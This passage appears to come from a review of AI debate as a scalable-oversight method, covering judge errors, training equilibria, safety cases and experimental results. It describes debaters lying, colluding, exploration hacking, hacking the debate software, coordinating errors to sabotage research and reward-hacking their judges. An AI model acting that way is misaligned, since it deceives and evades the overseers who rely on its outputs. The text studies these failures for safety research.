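If the debaters agree on three statements about functors that together imply a fourth, and Alice denies the fourth, a judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that she is wrong just by following the form of the argument. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking logic full of words they don't know, or whether a debater could sneak in a statement that only looks logical.

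Checking an argument's form also works only when the debaters can handle its concepts mechanically. Much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, so it has no clear form for the judge to check. Some arguments may depend on methods of reasoning that people haven't discovered. A debater would first have to convince the judge that such a method was sound, which might be impossible.

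A related difficulty arises when the judge has to weigh several pieces of evidence together. Debates are short because refuting one point is enough to win, but this rule may feel wrong to a judge. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe Bob because of the moving one. For cases that rest on many weak clues, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each clue, so that an opponent can attack a clue only if that confidence is overstated.

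Barnes and Christiano found that judges need to score debaters' stated probabilities carefully. Suppose a claim is 98% likely, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They switched to a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the honest debater scores better on average.

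Clues may also depend on one another, as when ten studies share a faulty dataset. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that existing protocols, including debate, may fail on some tasks because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### The perpetual motion machine

In an online discussion, the commenter bhauth raised the problem of missing concepts with Rohin Shah. In bhauth's example, an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss isn't familiar with the idea. The inventor plugs something into the box, it works, and your boss is impressed. If you suggest checking whether other machines run forever, the inventor points to the sun, which has kept going for as long as anyone has watched it.

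Shah saw several ways to respond. You could point out that a machine producing a little electricity now is no evidence that it can produce electricity forever. If you and the inventor are copies of the same AI, you probably know how the trick works and can explain it. You could also question another copy of the inventor, which might admit in a different context that such machines are impossible.

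Or you could break your claim into parts: energy is conserved, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no infinite source of it. The inventor has to dispute one of these, and the debate continues on that part alone until it reaches something concrete, such as an experiment the boss can run. The boss can then reach the right verdict without learning why perpetual motion is impossible. Shah acknowledged that this approach would probably run into obfuscated arguments.

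bhauth replied that no practical number of experiments adds up to a law of physics unless the judge has concepts such as entropy and potential energy. Without them, the boss would have to consider every type of machine separately. And what if the boss asks "What is energy?" and nobody can explain it?

Shah answered that he didn't much mind if debate failed in that case. He thinks arbitrarily scalable debate depends on a *universality assumption*, which rules out concepts that the judge could never understand. Even if the assumption is false, he doesn't expect a judge to face concepts in practice that it couldn't understand given unlimited time and explanation. He would also build up alignment in stages, "to keep the gaps between debaters and the judge relatively small". bhauth thought that such gaps in understanding already exist between people, about every 35 IQ points. Shah pointed out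 that human arguments allow far less time and explanation than he had in mind.

Shah's replies deal fairly well with the box, because physicists have already turned their concepts into laws and experiments. They give less support to the claim that debate works however far the debaters outstrip the judge, because his theoretical case relies on the universality assumption and his practical case requires the gap to be small.

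The assumption is plausible in a weak form, since a patient person with enough paper can follow any computer program one instruction at a time. But they could do so without knowing what the program's symbols stand for or whether they would want the result. Judges also have limited time, and long explanations are easier to obfuscate.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Several proposals for dealing with systematic human error come from UK AISI. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He then lets Bob choose, before the debate, a rule that selects up to a fraction ε of the questions a judge might face. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob can replace the judge's answer with his own.

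If Alice builds a false argument on questions the judge gets wrong, Bob can overrule the judge on exactly those questions. But he can also overrule correct answers, so a true claim wins only if its argument still holds whichever fraction ε of the answers he overrules. Irving's version assumes debaters with unbounded power, and he is less sure what happens when their power is limited.

Bob's rule could be far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, instead, just as cross-examination uses saved copies of a debater. Cliff decides whether to reject each question, and is reset each time so that he can't adapt his answers to the debate. He is also tested on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to think through a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

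The error rate ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might ask them strange questions that almost never come up in ordinary life, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they may not know how often those questions ordinarily come up, and they would still have to assume an error rate.

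A commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes give better answers, which would help to estimate ε. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much error the system can guard against while still making progress, which may be less than people actually make.

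Dai also doubted that many arguments would still work given Bob's new power. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that correctly reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, Bob can reject every relevant answer, since these are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Arguments about a narrow subject in medicine or history could have the same weakness, because they depend on a small share of the questions a person might face.

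Buhl and colleagues make a simpler proposal, to let debaters block the types of claim that people tend to get wrong. Developers would have to know what those types are. Buhl and colleagues' safety case also needs evidence that people's systematic errors are bounded, and that the model imitating people's verdicts adds only a bounded amount of further error. Developers could check verdicts from trial debates in mathematics against known answers, but the results might not carry over to other subjects. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

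UK AISI also wants researchers to study whether weighting training signals by the judges' confidence would help. Experiments with people by Carro and colleagues provide some early support. Keeping only the verdicts that judges gave with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but it meant discarding nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have barely examined the human judgments that alignment training depends on. They identify five bottlenecks: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. Better debate rules might help with attention and expertise, but they can't settle which values the judge should apply.

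### Proof checkers

For questions that a formal proof can settle, developers already have a judge very close to the one in the theorems. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. Software bugs aside, it makes no mistakes. It also has no prior beliefs, and jargon and padding don't affect it. As of 2026, proof checkers reliably check mathematics written by AI, without a debate or a second AI system.

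When a proof can be checked in Lean, the gap in ability between the model and the judge hardly matters. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or require any understanding of the concepts in it, so the same checker will work for a far more capable model. This is the NP case from the 2018 paper "AI safety via debate", in which a model makes a single statement and has no opponent. A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the question they wanted to ask, but that is usually much easier than following the proof.

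Wang's experiment shows that a reliable check can improve training even if it looks only at the final answer. Rewards from the AI judges did not clearly improve either model. When Wang instead rewarded the larger of the two models for correct answers, the same training raised its accuracy by about five percentage points.

Most questions have no checker because nobody can state them in a formal language. There is no formal definition of a good holiday, a promising research plan or a fair policy. Even when a question is precise, such as whether a drug is safe, the answer usually rests on evidence rather than deduction from axioms. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 as an example of AI's progress in mathematics. They add that judging a scientific explanation or a new hypothesis often takes more than checking a final answer.

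Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy" and think people's judgments of them are systematically flawed. They also expect training to concentrate an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Developers can use proof checkers for the mathematical parts of a debate, as the work on prover-estimator debate suggested, but the human judge would still have to decide the fuzzy parts.

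## Does training produce the play the theorems assume?

Even a judge who never makes a mistake can only choose between the arguments the debaters offer. If neither debater is good at finding flaws, the judge will reward lies that nobody has exposed. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the debaters play at or near an equilibrium, so the theorems apply to real systems only if training produces such play.

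The 2018 debate paper didn't test whether training produces the play the theorems assume. In its handwritten-digit game, the debaters searched through 10,000 possible continuations before each move, so they didn't have to learn anything. For real debates, Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would find an approximate equilibrium and stay there.

### Honest debaters that forget how to refute

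They also described how training might go round in circles.

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and on the way they learn to point out flaws.
2. Now that neither of them lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how to do it.
3. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The other debater then has to learn to refute lies again, and the cycle can repeat. Whether the finished system is honest could depend on when the developers happened to stop training.

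One remedy is to make the debaters also play against older versions of themselves, so that they keep facing some dishonest opponents. The first AlphaGo used a pool of past versions, but later ones did without it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge. Its success in Go is encouraging, but the rules of Go determine the winner, whereas a debater can also win more often by finding weaknesses in the judge.

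Training will never reach an equilibrium exactly, so it also matters how debaters behave near one. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge. They call this hope "far from a solid argument" and expect that whether it holds will depend on the judge's instructions, especially on how much credit to give for a better argument compared with exposing a flaw.

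A win-or-lose reward could make matters worse. A Go player who is behind will often start a big, risky fight, because losing by 50 points is no worse than losing by one. A losing debater might gamble on a misleading argument for the same reason. Scoring each debate on a scale from −1 to 1 would discourage gambles that lower a debater's average score, but judges would have to give much finer verdicts.

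### Too many possible moves

In a debate, every possible statement is a move. If a statement is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> moves to choose from. Many standard methods for learning an equilibrium have to consider every move, which is infeasible with this many.

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) look for methods that avoid this. They measure learning by *regret*, how much more a player would have won over T rounds by always playing the single move that was best in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

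Their players use an oracle, a black box that looks at the opponent's past moves and returns the best reply. The oracle stands in for a capable AI model. Exact best replies aren't enough in general, partly because an opponent can predict them. But if the oracle adds some random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret grows no faster than a constant times

√(T ln N)

where N is the number of moves. With 2<sup>1000</sup> moves and ignoring the constant, regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds. So the number of possible statements doesn't in itself make an equilibrium impossible to learn.

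However, the oracle does the hardest part, which is picking the best of 2<sup>1000</sup> statements. Debaters with limited power can't do this when they face an obfuscated argument. The guarantee also concerns average play over all the rounds. Two debaters could keep cycling between honesty and lying while their average play approached an equilibrium. The result would then apply to a system that picked one of its past versions at random, but not necessarily to the latest version.

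### Keeping the debaters equally strong

Suppose Alice writes a large change to a company's software, and it contains a flaw that appears only with the version of a library that the company's servers use. Once someone points this out, the judge can check the version number in a minute. If Bob can find the flaw, it hardly matters how much less the judge knows about programming. But if Alice is so far ahead that Bob can't find it, the judge never hears about it. A somewhat better judge would help only if they could find the flaw alone. Debate can therefore fail because one debater is much stronger than the other, even where it would work with a judge far weaker than both.

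Self-play removes the gap in ability between the debaters by using the same network for both sides. It also keeps the difficulty about right throughout training, because Alice at first only has to beat an opponent that argues at random, and each improvement on one side makes it a harder opponent for the other.

Two copies of a network can still have different information during a debate, because each reasons privately. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it produced its earlier statements. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute, since a debater might see that its opponent is lying and still have no argument the judge can follow.

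A network that plays both sides might also cooperate with itself. The main protection is that the game is zero-sum, so no joint plan can make both debaters better off. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty in advance, and the debaters could earn the reward by agreeing on a consistent set of lies. A very capable debater might also hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win every time. The other debater could win by reporting the attempt, but would have no reason to if the hack succeeded.

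The debaters could also collude by holding back. If Bob never tries the argument that would expose Alice, training can never reward it. This collusion is fragile when debaters try many different arguments, because Bob would eventually expose Alice by accident, win, and become more likely to do it again. But it could last if the model deliberately avoids those arguments.

### What the newer protocols ask of training

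In prover-estimator debate, the best probabilities for Bob to assign depend on how Alice plays, so he has to adjust whenever her strategy changes. The theorem is about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob responds to Alice, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Alice then learns from debates in which Bob is already close to his best response.

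The theorem also requires play very close to equilibrium. In a game where the largest stake is 1, with ρ = 4 and three levels, it guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if neither player could raise its average payoff by as much as 1/25,600.

In the October 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy instead. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, training for a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable in practice. The paper includes no training experiment, but there is good reason to expect this, because each debater's best strategy stays the same when the other's strategy changes. Neither has to keep adapting to the other.

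This doesn't quite rule out the bad cycle. When Alice is always honest, Bob loses whatever he does, so training gives him no reason to keep checking properly. Once he gets careless, Alice can benefit from lying again. Bob's strategy in the new protocol is a calculation, so for simple enough arguments developers could program it instead of training it, and he would keep checking properly even when Alice is always honest.

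Training would still only weakly discourage Alice from lying, because a lie may lose just one run in 4,096 when ρ = 4 and there are six levels. Developers could instead reward her only when she wins all of about 19,000 runs, but then every training question would need up to 19,000 verdicts. A model that predicts human verdicts would have to supply nearly all of them.

Prover-estimator debate has the advantage that Alice's average payoff can reveal a failure even when nobody knows the right answers. In the three-level example, the honest prover earns 1/256. If Alice earns clearly less than that, either training hasn't found the honest strategy or the questions don't have stable arguments that she can make.

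A payoff of 1/256 or more is harder to interpret, because Alice may be honest or Bob may be bad at setting odds. Developers could hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob to see whether her payoff drops. Measuring her average payoff to within a tenth of 1/256 could take more than a million debates if Bob gives the last claim a 50% chance, because the human verdict then moves her payoff up or down by 0.5.

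### What happened when researchers trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early test in which models debated questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. As the models got better at winning, their debates became slightly but significantly more useful for finding the right answer. Training a single model to argue for an assigned answer worked less well, partly because the judge was easier to exploit when the model had no opponent. The debaters' advantage was access to the story, so the experiment provides little evidence about debaters who reason better than the judge.

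Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to the original proposal. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward, to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training.

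Alice wrote a solution, and Bob, played by the same network, wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

| What the reward came from | Best accuracy on new problems |
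|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's opinion alone and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues care more that debate kept accuracy from falling after its peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to get wrong solutions past the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. On a task where nobody knows the right answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so staying near the peak matters more than two extra percentage points.

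Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's side, so debate took longer to reach its peak. In early runs, Bob's critiques grew until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Both sides used the same network, so a difference in ability between the debaters did not cause this imbalance.

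Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such limit, debate training will probably end with the debaters hacking the judge. But the limits stop Bob from explaining a complicated flaw in full. That could become a serious restriction if debaters get further ahead of the judge and need longer explanations.

They also tried a weaker judge. Alice learned to exploit it sooner, but letting her reply to Bob's critique made up for this. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference with models they hadn't trained to debate. In both studies the judge was an AI model not very far behind the debaters, so the results cover only a small part of the range of ability gaps that the theorems allow.

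A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) went less well. Kenton and colleagues report that training made the solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the exploitation got worse. They note that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the team limited how long it could reason. The two experiments differ in several other ways too, so it isn't clear why their results differed. Carro and colleagues, reviewing this work in October 2026, called debate training promising but said that preventing exploitation of the judge was an open challenge.

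### Training critics to be accurate

Training can also reward a critic for being right instead of for winning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. One model writes a proof, and a second, the verifier, lists the proof's faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded the verifier for matching mathematicians' scores, but it could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing the faults.

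They closed the loophole with a third model, which checks whether the faults are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

format × score accuracy × quality of the criticism

so a good score no longer earns anything if the criticism is worthless. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the third model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

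As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the third model check the faults the verifier reported. In the last two rounds of training, these checks replaced human grading entirely. With a lot of computing power at test time, the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

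*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this kind of training "debate-like", and the training shows that criticism of criticism can work at scale. But the verifier gains nothing by beating the proof writer, so the training isn't zero-sum and doesn't test whether debaters reach an equilibrium. It also started from proofs that experts could grade, which developers won't have for questions beyond any expert's ability.

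### A safety case for a trained debater

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. Their safety case has four main claims.

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
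4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

A reward that has stopped rising doesn't establish the first claim, because a very different strategy might do much better even when no small change to either debater helps. Fast algorithms can find Stackelberg equilibria when all the strategies fit in a table, but debate has far too many strategies for that. Buhl and colleagues count these algorithms as only weak evidence that training can find the equilibrium.

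Their biggest worry here is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. The reward would level off as it would at a real equilibrium.

The developer therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much higher rewards. One idea is to take many samples from a more trusted model and check how much reward the best one earns. Another is to keep training Bob against a fixed Alice, as in the test of Alice's payoff. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap in their case.

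Kenton and colleagues have one mildly reassuring result. When they prompted their models to behave in a misaligned way, training on the rewards overrode the instructions and accuracy rose, and it rose more with debate. But there is no particular reason to expect a model that is following a prompt to resist training. Guaranteeing exploration also helps only if the judge's verdicts are good, because a model that explores thoroughly against a bad judge will find more ways to fool it.

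The last two claims restrict how people can use the system. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the developers reset everything. Debates check its actions along the way, and training continues on the results. The developers use the paper only if it also passes several debates about whether it is true.

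They call this a *low-stakes* setting, because a few bad decisions can't do much damage before the next round of training corrects the system. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of one in 1,000, and it would need 20 bad actions to sabotage the research. It makes two errors per run on average, and if the errors are independent, it will practically never make 20 in one run. But a system with the same error rate could coordinate its errors, making 20 in one run out of ten and none in the others. The developer would have to rule out this kind of coordination, which is one reason for resetting the datacentre after every run.

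The safety case also assumes the system is not extremely superhuman. A far more capable system might need fewer actions to do serious damage, or might manipulate its own training by predicting how each update would change it. Buhl and colleagues think careful use of early systems could meet these conditions, and that such systems could help with the research needed to make later ones safe. They expect the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Continued training doesn't help if the first mistake is catastrophic, so developers would need some other assurance that the system behaves as well in use as it did in training.

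## What do experiments with weaker judges show?

Researchers can fairly easily measure how well a weaker judge does with debates between today's models, though guarantees about training are hard to get. They have two models argue over questions with known answers and count how often the judge picks the right side. In most of these experiments, the researchers prompt existing models to argue rather than training them to debate.

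### What a test of the claim needs

An experiment with one judge and one pair of debaters can't show that debate works however far the debaters outstrip the judge, because it tests only one gap in ability. To see how the results change as the gap grows, researchers have to widen it in steps while keeping the questions, rules and length of the debates the same.

Experiments can widen the gap between debaters and judge by using weaker judges or stronger debaters, but the two aren't equivalent. A weaker judge usually scores lower even without a debate, because it knows less. Strengthening the debaters while keeping the same judge is closer to the situation people worry about.

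The judge's accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. One baseline is the judge answering alone. Another is consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer. In most versions the researchers choose that answer at random, so the consultant often defends a false one.

Finally, the gap between the debaters and the judge has to be one of ability. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But the debaters' advantage over the judge was access to the text, as in the self-play experiment with stories. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that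 some of the benefit came from finding evidence and not from better checking.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, coding and logic questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and four models served as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But on the text-only questions with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, and the researchers concluded that it was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so its results don't show whether debate works when the debaters are more capable than the judge.

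The paper also compared stronger and weaker debaters. Stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts on the hidden-text questions but made little difference on the others. This is the right kind of comparison for testing the claim, though all of these models are far behind current ones.

### Thirteen models judging one another

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as both judges and debaters. In each pairing, one model judged while another argued both sides of a question for three rounds. They took 20 questions from each of four datasets, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions.

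To measure general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which only differences matter. A player rated J beats a player rated D with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(D − J)/400</sup>)

so a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times in eleven. The 13 models ran from 1,103 points for a small Llama model to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o, a spread of 274.

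Engels and colleagues then gave each model two more ratings, one as a judge of debates and one as a debater. The judge wins if it picks the right answer, and the debater wins if the judge picks the wrong one. On TruthfulQA, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at getting a judge to pick the wrong answer. Results were similar on two of the other datasets. On the fourth, BoolQ, general ability made little difference in either role.

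This result is roughly what a defender of debate would hope for. When a stronger model argues both sides, both the lies and the rebuttals improve, and in these debates the two improvements seem to have cancelled out. The judge's success depended on its own ability, not on how far ahead the debaters were. But in another game from the same study, where one model hid a backdoor in a computer program and another tried to spot it, extra general ability helped the hider more than the inspector.

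Three limitations weaken the debate result. With 20 questions, each pairing's accuracy is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Stronger judges may have known more of the answers beforehand, which would also raise their ratings. The debaters were following prompts, so a flat line could mean either that stronger models are no better at deceiving judges or only that they had not been trained to deceive them.

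### Nested oversight and the 51.7% figure

Engels and colleagues also used their ratings to study nested oversight, which divides a wide capability gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on.

Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but all of them must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer beats a system of equal general ability ten times in eleven, and its lead shrinks by one point for every point by which the system is more capable. Against a system 400 points ahead, it wins half the time. If it covers that gap in two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time, so two steps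 are best here. If the game strongly favours the overseer, more steps help, and the best number approaches the gap multiplied by 0.0058, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points.

For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate the following chances of success.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (villagers try to identify a hidden killer) | 13.5% |
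| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame (a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping) | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, because a debate has two sides and a judge who tosses a coin succeeds 50% of the time in a single step. Engels and colleagues give this as the reason the curve for debate levels off near 50%. Elasky and colleagues cite debate's rate as the highest of the four games, but the comparison means very little, because a player who acts at random in the other three almost never wins.

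The figure is also an extrapolation, because no two models in the experiment were 400 points apart. It assumes that the straight lines fitted to the data continue beyond the observed range. The calculation also multiplies single-step results rather than testing a full chain of oversight. Engels and colleagues note that the steps in a real chain might depend on one another, which could reduce or worsen errors.

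Success here means that a judge picked the right answer in a debate about a quiz question, so even a high success rate would not have meant that the overseen model was safe to promote. A model could lose such debates whenever it lied and still be a bad judge of the next model, for instance because it shares that model's blind spots. The 51.7% rests on too little data to show that debate fails across a wide gap. Taken at face value, though, it is a prediction that the judge will have almost no idea which debater is right.

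### When the judge can see the whole problem

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues are a better test of a gap in ability, because the judge sees the full problem and the proposed solution. The problems were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model proposes a solution, a critic based on the same model agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

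Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that accepts everything scores badly, even if most of the solutions are correct. The last column of the table gives the change in macro-F1 when the judge hears from a critic as well as the proposer.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
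|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. The changes of +1.4 and −0.2 could easily be due to chance.

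The judge gap, measured by how many problems each model can solve, doesn't explain these results. The gap is about nine points in both of the first two rows, but debate helped only one of the judges. The two logic pairings have by far the widest gaps and some of the largest gains. That is encouraging for debate, but the tasks and models also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

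The critic's advantage over the judge at *checking* solutions predicted the results much better, and the critic had no such advantage in the two pairings where debate made no difference. Every debater was considerably better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that didn't help when the judge could check them just as well.

The judge also had to check the solution for itself. Elasky and colleagues examined the judges' reasoning in cases where the verdict was correct. In these cases, gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution on its own 82% of the time when it heard only from the proposer, but 31% of the time when there was also a critic, because it then mostly summarised the disagreement. In the three successful pairings, judges that heard from a critic did their own checking at least 91% of the time.

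Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, a share that fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. It rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Accepting wrong solutions is the more important error to fix if the verdicts are used as rewards, because it teaches the model to produce more like them.

In the successful pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critic. They had in effect adopted the critic's opinion, which works well when the critic is honest. In this experiment the critic could choose its side and had no particular reason to mislead the judges, but a critic trained to win might mislead them.

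Rebuttals hardly mattered in the successful pairings, where judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. This is good news for anyone who wants to label answers cheaply, but it limits the experiment as a test of the theory, because debate needs extra rounds to get from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to PSPACE. One well-chosen input can show that a program is wrong, so these problems may not need a longer debate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about arguments that need more rounds.

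### People and smaller models

Carro and colleagues kept the debaters fixed and varied the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words.

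The judges were eight AI models and, across five experiments, 507 people. In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read the debate, and chose again. The table shows the percentage who chose correctly before and after the debate, and the same percentages for the AI judges for which the paper gives both. The AI results are for judges that the researchers had not instructed to hold any particular belief.

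| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B was fairly accurate before reading the debates but no better than guessing afterward.

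The people improved the most, but they started below 50%, partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. Those people went from 20% to 44%, and the others from 62% to 70%. About 21% of participants switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. But with 92 people, the group's final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the experiment doesn't establish that people do better than chance after a debate.

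Consultancy did worse than debate. Another 80 people questioned a single model that defended one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49% while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also found that debate led to more accurate judgments of claims about COVID-19 than consultancy did. Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant argued against what a judge already believed. In those cases, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

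Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate, because a judge close to the debaters has little to learn from them and one far below them can't evaluate what they say. They call this reading tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. It also doesn't fit well with the results for human judges, who presumably had the widest gap and gained the most.

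The human judges may have lacked facts more than ability. Most adults can understand that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and could look it up in a few minutes. The larger AI models could already answer most of the questions, so the debates gave them less new information. Carro and colleagues similarly say that debate probably helps most when it supplies information the judge is missing. If so, their human experiment resembles the experiments with hidden stories more than a dispute the judge couldn't resolve even with all the facts.

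The detective stories in the study by Liu and colleagues required more reasoning, and people did no better on them, averaging 52% correct over the two speaking orders. Most of those debates included a rhetorical trick, which made them harder than usual. Of the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The stories with clear physical evidence may just have been easier, but a simple experiment could test whether telling judges to look for it helps.

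### Questions that experts get wrong

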